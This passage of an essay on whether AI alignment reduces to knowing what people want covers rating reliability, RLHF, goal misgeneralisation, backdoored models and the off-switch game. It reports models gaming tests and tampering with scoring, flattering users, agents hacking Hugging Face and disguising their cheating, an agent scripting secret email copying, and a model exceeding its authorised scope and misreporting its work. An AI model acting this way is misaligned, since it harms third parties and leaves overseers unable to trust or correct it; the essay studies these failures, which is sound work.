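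Both conditions matter. If an extra unit of revenue always made up for a lost unit of well-being, and took no more resources to produce, the site could keep sacrificing well-being forever without reducing the total. The employee paid by the message doesn't meet the second condition, because she can't spend less than zero hours on quality. She would come closer to meeting it if she saved time by telling customers things that got the firm sued.

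Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes would prevent the loss. If the robot left every unmentioned attribute as it was, any gain on the measure would be a real gain. But the designer would have to get it to leave alone many things she hasn't listed. She could instead keep revising the measure, always choosing the attributes that matter most to her at the time. This helps if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and does not stop her from revising. In the model, combining both methods leads to the best possible outcome.

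There is also some experimental evidence that a bad measure can produce worse results when agents are more capable. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) cites research by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that reward outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about. Under the conditions they assume, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. A superintelligent robot with the wrong objective would rearrange the world to satisfy that objective, whereas an untrained robot is useless but safe because it just falls over and lies there.

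They accept that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually correct the objective. Their result concerns an extremely capable agent whose objective nobody corrects. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces good outcomes. So the theory doesn't predict that the owner's customer score will end in disaster, but it gives her reason to worry more about the score as her assistant improves.

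Rewarding actions instead of results avoids some of this danger, but it requires knowing which actions are good. The textbook chapter *Job Performance* makes a similar distinction between performance, which is what employees do, and effectiveness, which is what results from it. The owner can judge an assistant by whether it checked the order before replying, but only because she already knows that checking is a good idea. If she wants it to find better ways to keep customers than she can think of, she has to judge the results.

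### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask how employers have always managed with incomplete instructions. Economists use the term "complete contract" for an agreement that specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every possible situation. Almost nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, thinking and drafting take time, and a court can't enforce a clause about something it can't verify. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

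They argue that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that misspecified rewards are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, the designers of the boat race weren't unusually careless.

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. After training, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't cover vases either. The law and her community's customs add terms to the contract that aren't written in it. She knows she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would probably feel guilty.

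A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes hold medical supplies for dying patients, the robot should probably break the vase, unless the patients regard it as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can work out what a community would condemn in a particular situation. They think this differs from learning preferences, because norms emerge from how people in a group respond to each other and aren't contained in any individual's ranking of the options. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* similarly proposes directing AI through legal standards, such as the duties a trustee owes a client.

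The vase example is less troubling now than in 2018. A language model has learned from many descriptions of people being careful with other people's property, and it can usually tell that the owner of the boxes doesn't want broken china. But a contract for human work relies on the worker having reasons to act on the unwritten terms as well as knowing them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise that a machine would need to predict what the community condemns and also give weight to it.

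### A job description for a language model

AI companies now write long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. The Model Spec is written in ordinary language. Under it, OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from developers who build products with the models, and developers' instructions take priority over users' requests. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change.

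Like a job description, OpenAI's Model Spec lists duties and establishes whose instructions take priority. If the owner of the mail-order firm used an OpenAI model, she would be the developer and her customers would be the users, so the model would normally follow her refund policy when a customer demanded an exception. The Model Spec also contains sample requests with better and worse replies. Rather like Flanagan's incidents, these show what a general instruction means in a particular case, although OpenAI can invent its examples and Flanagan collected his from experience.

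A job description can be short because a new employee has already learned most of what she needs. OpenAI has to write down much more, partly because its models serve people with very different purposes, and a mistake in the document can affect all of them. The document still can't cover everything, so OpenAI asks the model to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, rather than work to rule.

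Such a document may be a good description of what OpenAI wants, but it isn't a criterion, so the criterion problem remains. To train a model on it, people or other models have to judge whether particular replies comply, and those judgements can be deficient or contaminated. For example, a judge who sees only the final reply can't tell whether the model checked the facts or guessed correctly.

### Is this still a problem of knowing what people want?

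A defender of the reduction claim could fairly say that many gaps in job descriptions arise because the writers haven't discovered everything they want. The owner left out the packers' conversations because she hadn't realised that she valued them. Flanagan's technique is useful partly because it helps people notice such things, and people often learn what they want by trying to write it down. This supports the weak form of the claim.

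It doesn't support the strong form of the argument, which treats specification as routine engineering. The insurer could know that it wanted accurate payments and still have no quick way to recognise them, since checking a claim properly may take as long as processing it. The armed forces knew that they wanted good combat pilots but lacked a good measure, and decades of skilled work on the criterion problem suggest that finding one is seldom routine.

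The theory is less decisive than these cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the designer can't mention everything she cares about, and show what follows. They don't prove that no designer could ever write a complete list, so someone can accept every theorem in their paper and still believe that better tools will soon make complete specifications possible.

The defender might also say that the owner doesn't fully know what she wants until she knows what she would say about every vase, hurricane and angry customer. Those answers would amount to a complete set of instructions and leave little to specify. But finding them would include nearly all the work of specification, and nobody could finish it.

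A better defence is that a capable AI system might work from a rough description of its owner's aims and fill in the rest, as good employees do. Specification could then become close to routine, but the owner would be relying on the system to use its understanding on her behalf. The air traffic controllers of 1968 understood very well what the airlines wanted, and they followed the rulebook because they knew that doing so would not deliver it.

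## What does research on performance ratings say about training AI on human judgements?

Nobody can count good judgement, so if the owner of the mail-order firm wants to know how well her staff handle angry customers, she has to ask someone who sees their work to rate it. Most firms ask the supervisor. AI developers have the same difficulty with a language model's replies, so in RLHF they ask people called annotators to judge them. Industrial psychologists have studied supervisors' ratings for much longer than anyone has studied annotators'. The two literatures have developed almost separately, so most comparisons between supervisors and annotators are inferences that nobody has tested directly.

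### How far two supervisors agree

Suppose two supervisors rate the same clerks. The correlation between their ratings, called interrater reliability, is 1 if they agree completely about who is better and by how much, and 0 if one supervisor's ratings don't help predict the other's. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt combined the results of earlier research in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) and found an average of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings of overall performance. On average, then, two supervisors' ratings share only about half of their variation.

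More recent estimates are higher. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) included only studies in which both raters directly supervised the employee, and found an average reliability of 0.65 across 22 samples. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) also found 0.65, across 132 samples, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for everyone else. Managers' work may be harder to judge, and if so, similar work done by an AI system probably is too.

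A firm can improve on one supervisor's opinion by averaging several. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability R of the average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one supervisor's ratings have a reliability (r) of 0.52, the average of two supervisors' ratings has a reliability of 1.04 / 1.52, or 0.68. Averaging three raises it to 0.76 and four to 0.81, so a firm that wants a reliability of at least 0.80 needs four supervisors who all know the employee's work. With the newer figure of 0.65, three are enough. Few clerks have three supervisors, but an AI developer can show the same reply to as many annotators as it can afford.

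Asking one supervisor four times would not be as useful as asking four different supervisors. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt found that raters always agreed with themselves more than with each other. A supervisor who dislikes a clerk's accent will probably still dislike it next month, so her two ratings will match without being any more accurate.

### What goes into a rating

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, estimated how much of a rating depends on the person who gives it. They used two data sets, on 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves.

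| Source of differences in ratings | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's own tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

Most of the rest comes from small effects of the rater's position, such as being a boss. On these figures, who is rating a manager predicts her next rating better than how well she has worked. The figures are worse than a reliability of 0.52 suggests, partly because they include peers, who agree with each other less than supervisors do.

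One common tendency is leniency, which means giving everybody higher ratings than other raters would. Its opposite is severity. Another tendency is halo, in which a general impression affects ratings of separate qualities. A supervisor who finds a clerk charming may rate her as accurate without checking any of her work. Halo is hard to prove because good employees are often good at several things. Viswesvaran and Ones conclude that halo alone does not explain why ratings of different aspects of performance are correlated.

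Some psychologists object to treating all differences between raters as error. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that bosses, peers and subordinates may have different and perhaps equally valid views of the same person. A manager can be considerate to her boss and rude to her staff, and an average of their ratings would describe her inaccurately. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* raises a similar doubt about the figure of 0.52, since two supervisors may see different parts of the work. This objection is convincing when raters have seen different things, but less so when they have all read the same text, as annotators usually have. Annotators may still value different things in that text, though.

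Supervisors also give ratings they don't believe, as executives admitted in interviews that Longenecker, Sims and Gioia published in 1987. *Employee Reactions to Perceived Political Motives in Performance Appraisal* summarises their finding as supervisors claiming to inflate, deflate or otherwise manipulate ratings for their own ends. The Hong Kong university HKUST (2010) describes later research by Wang, Wong and Kwong, who found that raters inflate some ratings and deflate others, depending on the raters' goals and each person's performance. For example, a supervisor might overrate a weak clerk to avoid a quarrel.

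Training a supervisor to observe more carefully would not help here, because she already knows how good the clerk is. Rating the clerk is also work that the owner has delegated, and she has her own reasons for doing it badly. This distortion may help explain why Speer and colleagues found a reliability of 0.60 for ratings that firms used and 0.67 for ratings that researchers collected. The gap is small, though, and could have other causes.

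### Why more raters leave a shared bias in place

The Spearman–Brown formula describes how far raters agree, not whether they are right. Suppose the supervisors at the mail-order firm all like cheerful clerks and unintentionally give them higher ratings. In one supervisor's ratings, 40% of the variation comes from the quality of the clerks' work, 12% from their cheerfulness and 48% from quirks that no other supervisor shares. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that cheerful clerks work no better or worse than the rest.

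Two supervisors have the first two parts in common, so their reliability is 0.52. Averaging k ratings divides the individual part by k and leaves the other two as they were:

| Number of supervisors | Reliability | Variation due to quality | Variation due to cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 40% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 63% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 76% | 23% |

The average becomes a better guide to quality because the quirks cancel out. But cheerfulness also accounts for a larger share of what remains, and no number of supervisors would bring quality's share above 77%. The reliability of 0.99 doesn't show this, because a bias that every supervisor has counts as agreement.

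These ratings would probably be good enough for the owner to decide which clerks to promote, but they would be more dangerous as a reward for training an AI system. A system trained to raise its average rating can do so by working better or by being more cheerful, and cheerfulness may be much easier to produce.

### What annotators' judgements contain

Annotators can disagree widely with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at cases in which one person had rated the harmfulness of two requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. In 16.7% of these cases, the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Another scored the same friendly answer to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. If annotators resemble supervisors, two annotators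 will agree with each other even less than one agrees with herself.

Averaging would cancel out some of this inconsistency, but perhaps not all of it, because the less consistent annotators also tended to rate requests as less harmful. Including their ratings makes requests look safer on average. This link may arise only because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

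When annotators disagree, developers can't assume that the minority made a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research in which disagreement came from ambiguous material or from different values. This is similar to the point about bosses and subordinates.

In RLHF, annotators usually choose the better of two replies. This gives it one advantage over most performance appraisals, because a lenient annotator thinks well of both replies and her leniency cancels out. Halo doesn't cancel out, since an annotator who likes the warmer reply may also choose it when asked which is more accurate.

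Deliberate distortion is probably less of a problem, since annotators don't have to work with the model afterwards. But they are often paid for each task and may hurry. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists ways to monitor them, such as mixing in tasks with known answers and comparing annotators with each other, and argues that these methods run into difficulties with preferences. This is presumably partly because questions of taste have no known answers. An annotator whose pay depends on agreeing with the others also has a reason to guess what they will choose, which would turn individual quirks into a shared bias.

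### The agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies.

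About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so individual quirks should have had almost no effect on the total, but a liking for agreement that many users share would have remained. This closely matches the case of the supervisors and their cheerful clerks. However, the evidence is OpenAI's own early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, and nobody has published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

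Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they liked it. That test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied on the same sort of judgement as the new reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it followed the users' judgement.

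Rewarding flattery was mainly a failure of specification, because OpenAI knew it didn't want a model that flatters users. Its Model Spec already discouraged flattery, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. A defender of the reduction claim could still say that OpenAI had failed to discover what users want, since people who enjoy flattery today may regret it later. OpenAI partly agrees, saying in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

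### When AI models are the judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheap and do not tire. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined twelve of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, with the methods psychologists apply to human raters. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, and all but one also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times.

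On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human score and the most severe averaged 189 points below it. All twelve models correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by its correlation with people, as many do, would miss the difference in severity. Two trained people who marked the same English essays differed in average severity by only about 1% of the scale.

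Having the same model score an essay again made its scores more stable but hardly more accurate, much as repeated ratings from the supervisor who dislikes the clerk's accent would keep the same bias. Using different models helps only where their errors differ. Eleven of the twelve models were harsher than the human markers, and averaging all twelve would still leave the score about 88 points below the human one. The human scores are also imperfect, because each Brazilian essay had only one, from a website where students submit practice work.

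Sunkavalli also tried comparing a model's scores with people's on 100 essays and then correcting the model's average severity. This reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Much of the error remained because the models also disagreed with people about particular essays. Such a correction can also go out of date quickly, since replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points. Another remedy, asking the models to score each aspect of an essay separately, roughly halved the halo.

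The scoring instructions also affect ratings. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) reports that switching between two scoring procedures changed four AI raters' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) mentions that AI judges have their own biases, favouring citations, technical formatting and replies in a particular position. It also cites research in which people who saw a wrong label from an AI became less accurate themselves. If people have seen the AI's labels, their agreement with it is therefore not good evidence that either is right.

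Psychologists have a more systematic way to correct for severity, the many-facet Rasch model, and AI researchers have begun to use it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to people who judge whether online comments are hateful. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and models who rate summaries from 1 to 5 on several dimensions:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

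The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives a summary the score c + 1 instead of c. On the right, θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, and τ is how hard it is to get from c to c + 1. Raising ρ by 1 divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. When several raters have scored the same summaries, a computer can estimate all these numbers together and remove the effect of a strict rater.

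The model can't remove a bias that all the raters share. If every rater gives an agreeable summary the equivalent of an extra half point, the estimate of θ rises by half a point and the model fits just as well. To detect the bias, the researcher needs evidence from outside these ratings, such as someone's check of the summaries against the original text.

### Training the raters

Psychologists first tried to improve ratings by teaching supervisors to avoid errors such as halo and leniency. The results were inconsistent, plausibly because a supervisor trying to avoid halo might lower some of the ratings of a clerk who really is good at everything. In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training instead. *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) describes it as giving raters a standard of performance for each aspect of the work. Raters typically learn what poor, average and excellent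 work looks like, practise on examples, and compare their ratings with experts' ratings.

Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review and confirmed that the training makes ratings more accurate. But Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, found no significant effect after randomly assigning 47 surgeons to receive the training or not and having them assess trainees' stitching and knot tying. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

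Nobody seems to have tested frame-of-reference training under that name on people who judge AI outputs, but some developers do something very similar. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that annotators had to complete a calibration phase and that only those who agreed closely enough with expert labels were kept. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) suggests that one session is not enough, because its annotators were still finding new problems with the definitions weeks after they started.

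AI judges can receive similar training. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to deluded and distressed users, gave an AI judge three conversations that trained people had scored, to use as reference points. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compares its method to training new human annotators. A model labels some documents, and the researchers check its labels against correct ones and revise the guidelines where the model made mistakes.

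All of these methods bring raters closer to someone's idea of the right answer, so they can correct a bias only if that person doesn't share it. The owner of the mail-order firm could teach her annotators to mark down flattering replies by showing them examples that are pleasant but wrong. But she would have to notice the flattery first, and she may not if she likes it as much as her customers do.

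## If a machine knew what people want, would it do it?

Suppose the owner of the mail-order firm does notice the flattery, and her annotators learn to mark it down. After more training, her assistant can predict almost perfectly which replies she would approve of. It has a better description of what she wants than she could write herself. But she doesn't know whether the assistant will use it to serve her or only to work out when she is likely to object.

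The main objection to the strong form of the reduction claim is that a machine, like a person, can know what someone wants without trying to bring it about. A good con artist, for example, understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge to rob them.

Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment depends on this difference. He calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, although the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it was trying to give the operator what he wanted. Learning of this preference would make it more useful but no more aligned. He therefore treats working out what people want as a separate problem.

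A definition can't show which problem is harder. Christiano first wrote that the problems outside his definition were much less urgent, but later said he shouldn't have, because choosing a definition is a bad way to set research priorities. Others have objected that the definition leaves out important work, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. But it does draw attention to a difference between the problems. An assistant that is trying to serve its owner but doesn't know what she wants can ask her, watch her and check its guesses, whereas learning more about her won't make an assistant start trying to serve her.

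### A right reward and a wrong goal

Training a system with a reward doesn't guarantee that the system will aim for that reward, because different aims could lead to behaviour that earns it. Christiano compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, yet few people try to have as many children as possible.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues named the two ways training can go wrong in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Outer alignment fails when the reward doesn't match what the designers want, and inner alignment fails when the system acquires an aim that doesn't match the reward. The paper is about systems that search for ways to reach a goal, but many researchers now use the terms more loosely, for specifying any system's goal and getting the system to adopt it.

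Sometimes a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the standard example, from the early 2020s, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right anyway, still avoiding the obstacles.

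Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. More training on the same levels would not have helped, though more varied levels probably would have. Observers who try to infer what people want from their behaviour face the reverse problem, because many different rewards can explain one person's behaviour.

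The owner could have this problem even with a sound measure. Suppose she rewards the assistant only when an experienced colleague confirms that it has solved the customer's problem, but all the complaints in training are simple enough to solve in one reply. The assistant could learn either to solve problems or to end every conversation after one reply. She would not find out which until customers brought harder complaints.

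CoinRun supports only part of the objection, because the agent did not know what anyone wanted. The designers knew what they wanted and rewarded it, but the agent learned to do something else. A defender of the strong form can reply that varying the levels is routine engineering, which seems right for a simple video game.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* also describes a more worrying possibility, in which a system understands what its developers are rewarding but has a different aim. It might behave well during training so that they don't change that aim, then stop afterwards. In 2024 Hubinger and another group of colleagues tested whether training could remove a hidden flaw. As Dung recounts in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, they trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove this behaviour with further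 training on good answers, RLHF, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Sometimes all these methods together failed.

The researchers deliberately put the flaw in the models, so the experiment doesn't show how often such flaws arise by accident. But even though they knew exactly what was wrong, the standard methods could not always correct it.

### Systems that could state the aim

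The system that circled for points in the boat race knew nothing about races, so it couldn't have known that its designers wanted it to finish one. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts this with the behaviour of newer language models. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program. Instead, o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring system had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no every time.

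These answers don't prove that o3 had noticed the problem before METR asked. But METR found some evidence that it had in o3's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. OpenAI ran METR's cheating detector on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3 and shared the 15 most suspicious cases. METR's staff read these and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking.

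Telling o3 what the user wanted made little difference. On another task, METR told o3 in separate tests to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. With each instruction, o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR expects o3 could tell the situation was contrived.

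o3 did not cheat most of the time. On one collection of tasks METR detected reward hacking in only 0.7% of runs, although it may have missed some. On a different collection, where o3 could see exactly how METR would score its work, the rate was more than 43 times as high. Those tasks may also have been harder. Either way, it seems unlikely that o3 understood its users' intentions so much better on the first collection, so understanding alone probably doesn't explain when it cheated.

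METR had also paid people for good scores on its tasks, and knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few of them did.

A year later, cheating was common enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to find the length of task that Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, but the result depended mainly on how METR counted cheating attempts.

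| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, as the estimate is far beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. It also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

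### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents trying to cheat on a test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test would be scored.

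The agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues saw none conclude that it was an intended part of the test. Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, though one refused to take part and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

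The agents also worked hard to make their cheating look honest. They believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They almost certainly needed some idea of what an honest solution looked like to try to fake one.

The agents' goals are harder to identify. Some gave up their own chance of a good score to gather information for the others. One wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to data, but another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The first agent dropped the idea, although the agents were using a hacked system at the time. They had apparently adopted some of the rules people want them to follow, but not the rule against breaking into other people's computers.

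Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to study, so they relied heavily on AI models to read them. They based their finding about what the agents understood on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. The agents' own words are good evidence that some recognised the limits of their task, but the researchers give no precise figure for how many did.

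Two months later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model went beyond the work it was authorised to do without checking back, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Users want a model that persists, but persistence may also lead it to cross limits that a model that gave up sooner would never have reached.

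The cancellation is weaker evidence for the objection than o3's ten answers, because a model can exceed its authority by misunderstanding what it is allowed to do. For the same reason, it is hard to draw conclusions from the number of incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had classed two new incidents as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

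In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem. This claim helps OpenAI's defense, but METR had already seen reward hacking in models from more than one developer.

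### Were the rewards to blame?

There is a simpler explanation for these failures. Developers train models on many tasks that a computer program scores, and if a trick earns full marks, training reinforces it. The models may therefore have learned just what the developers rewarded, and the developers may have rewarded the wrong thing. If so, these are failures of specification, like the boat race.

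METR accepts much of this explanation. Its tests gave o3 no reward for a high score, so it thinks the model had learned to cheat in earlier training. The tests are probably more like the tasks on which developers train models to score highly than like the training that teaches models to follow people's instructions. METR thinks more training in following instructions, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop models from exploiting automatic scoring. OpenAI gives some support for this. It says GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one it cancelled, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it lists changes to grading in training among its improvements.

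The explanation may well be right, but it doesn't make the strong form of the reduction claim true. METR knew it wanted a fast program and not a copied answer, and o3 could state this too. If the reward was at fault, the false premise is the one about specification rather than the one about adoption. The strong form holds only if correcting the reward is routine engineering.

Getting a model to do what people want doesn't look routine so far. Developers already had a commercial reason to remove cheating in 2025. One method is to have another model watch for cheating and penalise it. METR warns that this also encourages cheating that the monitor can't detect, and OpenAI has found that models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly. Fixing loopholes in the scoring program is safer, but someone has to find them first. Rewards based on people's judgements have loopholes too, as the flattering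 version of GPT-4o showed.

Corrections may also have side effects. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that outsiders plant in material a model reads. If so, a measure intended to protect users made the model behave worse in another way.

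Even a successful correction is hard to recognise. Sol's misconduct was fairly easy to see, which reassured METR somewhat because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The owner of the mail-order firm would have the same worry about an assistant that behaved perfectly in every conversation she checked.

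Independent investigations could help establish how far the rewards caused the misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to examine whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs. In November, Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI would let several outside groups study its training data and intermediate versions of its models, although it can still withhold some material. Finding a training run that had rewarded the misbehaviour would greatly strengthen the case for faulty specification.

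But a critic can blame any failure on the specification. In CoinRun, the reward was right, but a critic could say that the designers should have specified better levels. If "specification" includes everything that would have given the system the right aim, every failure of adoption becomes a failure of specification. Dung notes that some researchers doubt whether the division into outer and inner alignment is useful. Cases like CoinRun make that doubt reasonable, but they don't support the strong form, because on either account the designers knew what they wanted and that was not enough.

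### The off-switch game

Russell's assistance game offers a better reply. It has two players, a person and a machine, and the machine must maximise a payoff that only the person knows. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) showed why such a machine would have a reason to let people stop it.

Suppose the assistant is thinking of sending a free replacement to every customer whose parcel is late. It believes that there is a 60% chance that this would be worth +10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that it would be an expensive mistake, worth −20. The owner knows which. The assistant can act at once, drop the plan, or propose the plan and let her decide:

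- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Dropping the plan is worth 0.
- Letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad.

More generally, an owner who knows what is good for her and chooses accordingly will allow a plan if its value to her, U, is positive and stop it if U is negative. For an assistant that doesn't know U, letting her decide is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than it would expect from acting or from dropping the plan. If the assistant wants what is good for her, it has no reason to disable its off switch.

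Deferring to her is worth less if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, letting her decide is worth 6 − 14e. That is better than dropping the plan as long as e is below about 43%.

Whether the assistant defers also depends on how confident it is. Suppose the owner is wrong 10% of the time. If the assistant is 60% sure that the plan is good, letting her decide is worth 4.6, so it defers. If it is 99% sure, acting is worth 9.7 and letting her decide only 8.9, so it goes ahead without her. That is sensible if its confidence is justified, but dangerous if it has misunderstood her.

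The off-switch game is therefore an awkward defence of the strong form, which is about what would happen if we knew what people want. An assistant that also knew this would have no uncertainty left, so it would gain nothing by letting the owner decide. It would still serve her well, but only because its objective was already her good.

To see how much depends on that objective, suppose another assistant has the same beliefs, but its only objective is to raise the customer score. Sending the replacements is worth +10 to it whether or not they ruin the firm. The owner still approves the plan 60% of the time.

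| Choice | Average value to an assistant that wants what is good for the owner | Average value to an assistant that wants a high customer score |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 10 |
| Drop the plan | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | 6 | 6 |

The assistant that wants a high score knows just as much about the owner, but it scores highest by acting without asking her. Learning more about what she wants would help it predict when she would refuse, but would not give it a reason to ask.

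The off-switch game therefore assumes, like the rest of Russell's scheme, that adoption has already succeeded. Engineers who used rewards to train such a robot would have to make sure it learned to value the person's good and not, for example, the approval of whoever controls the off switch. Those two aims might earn the same reward throughout training, as getting the coin and reaching the far right did in CoinRun.

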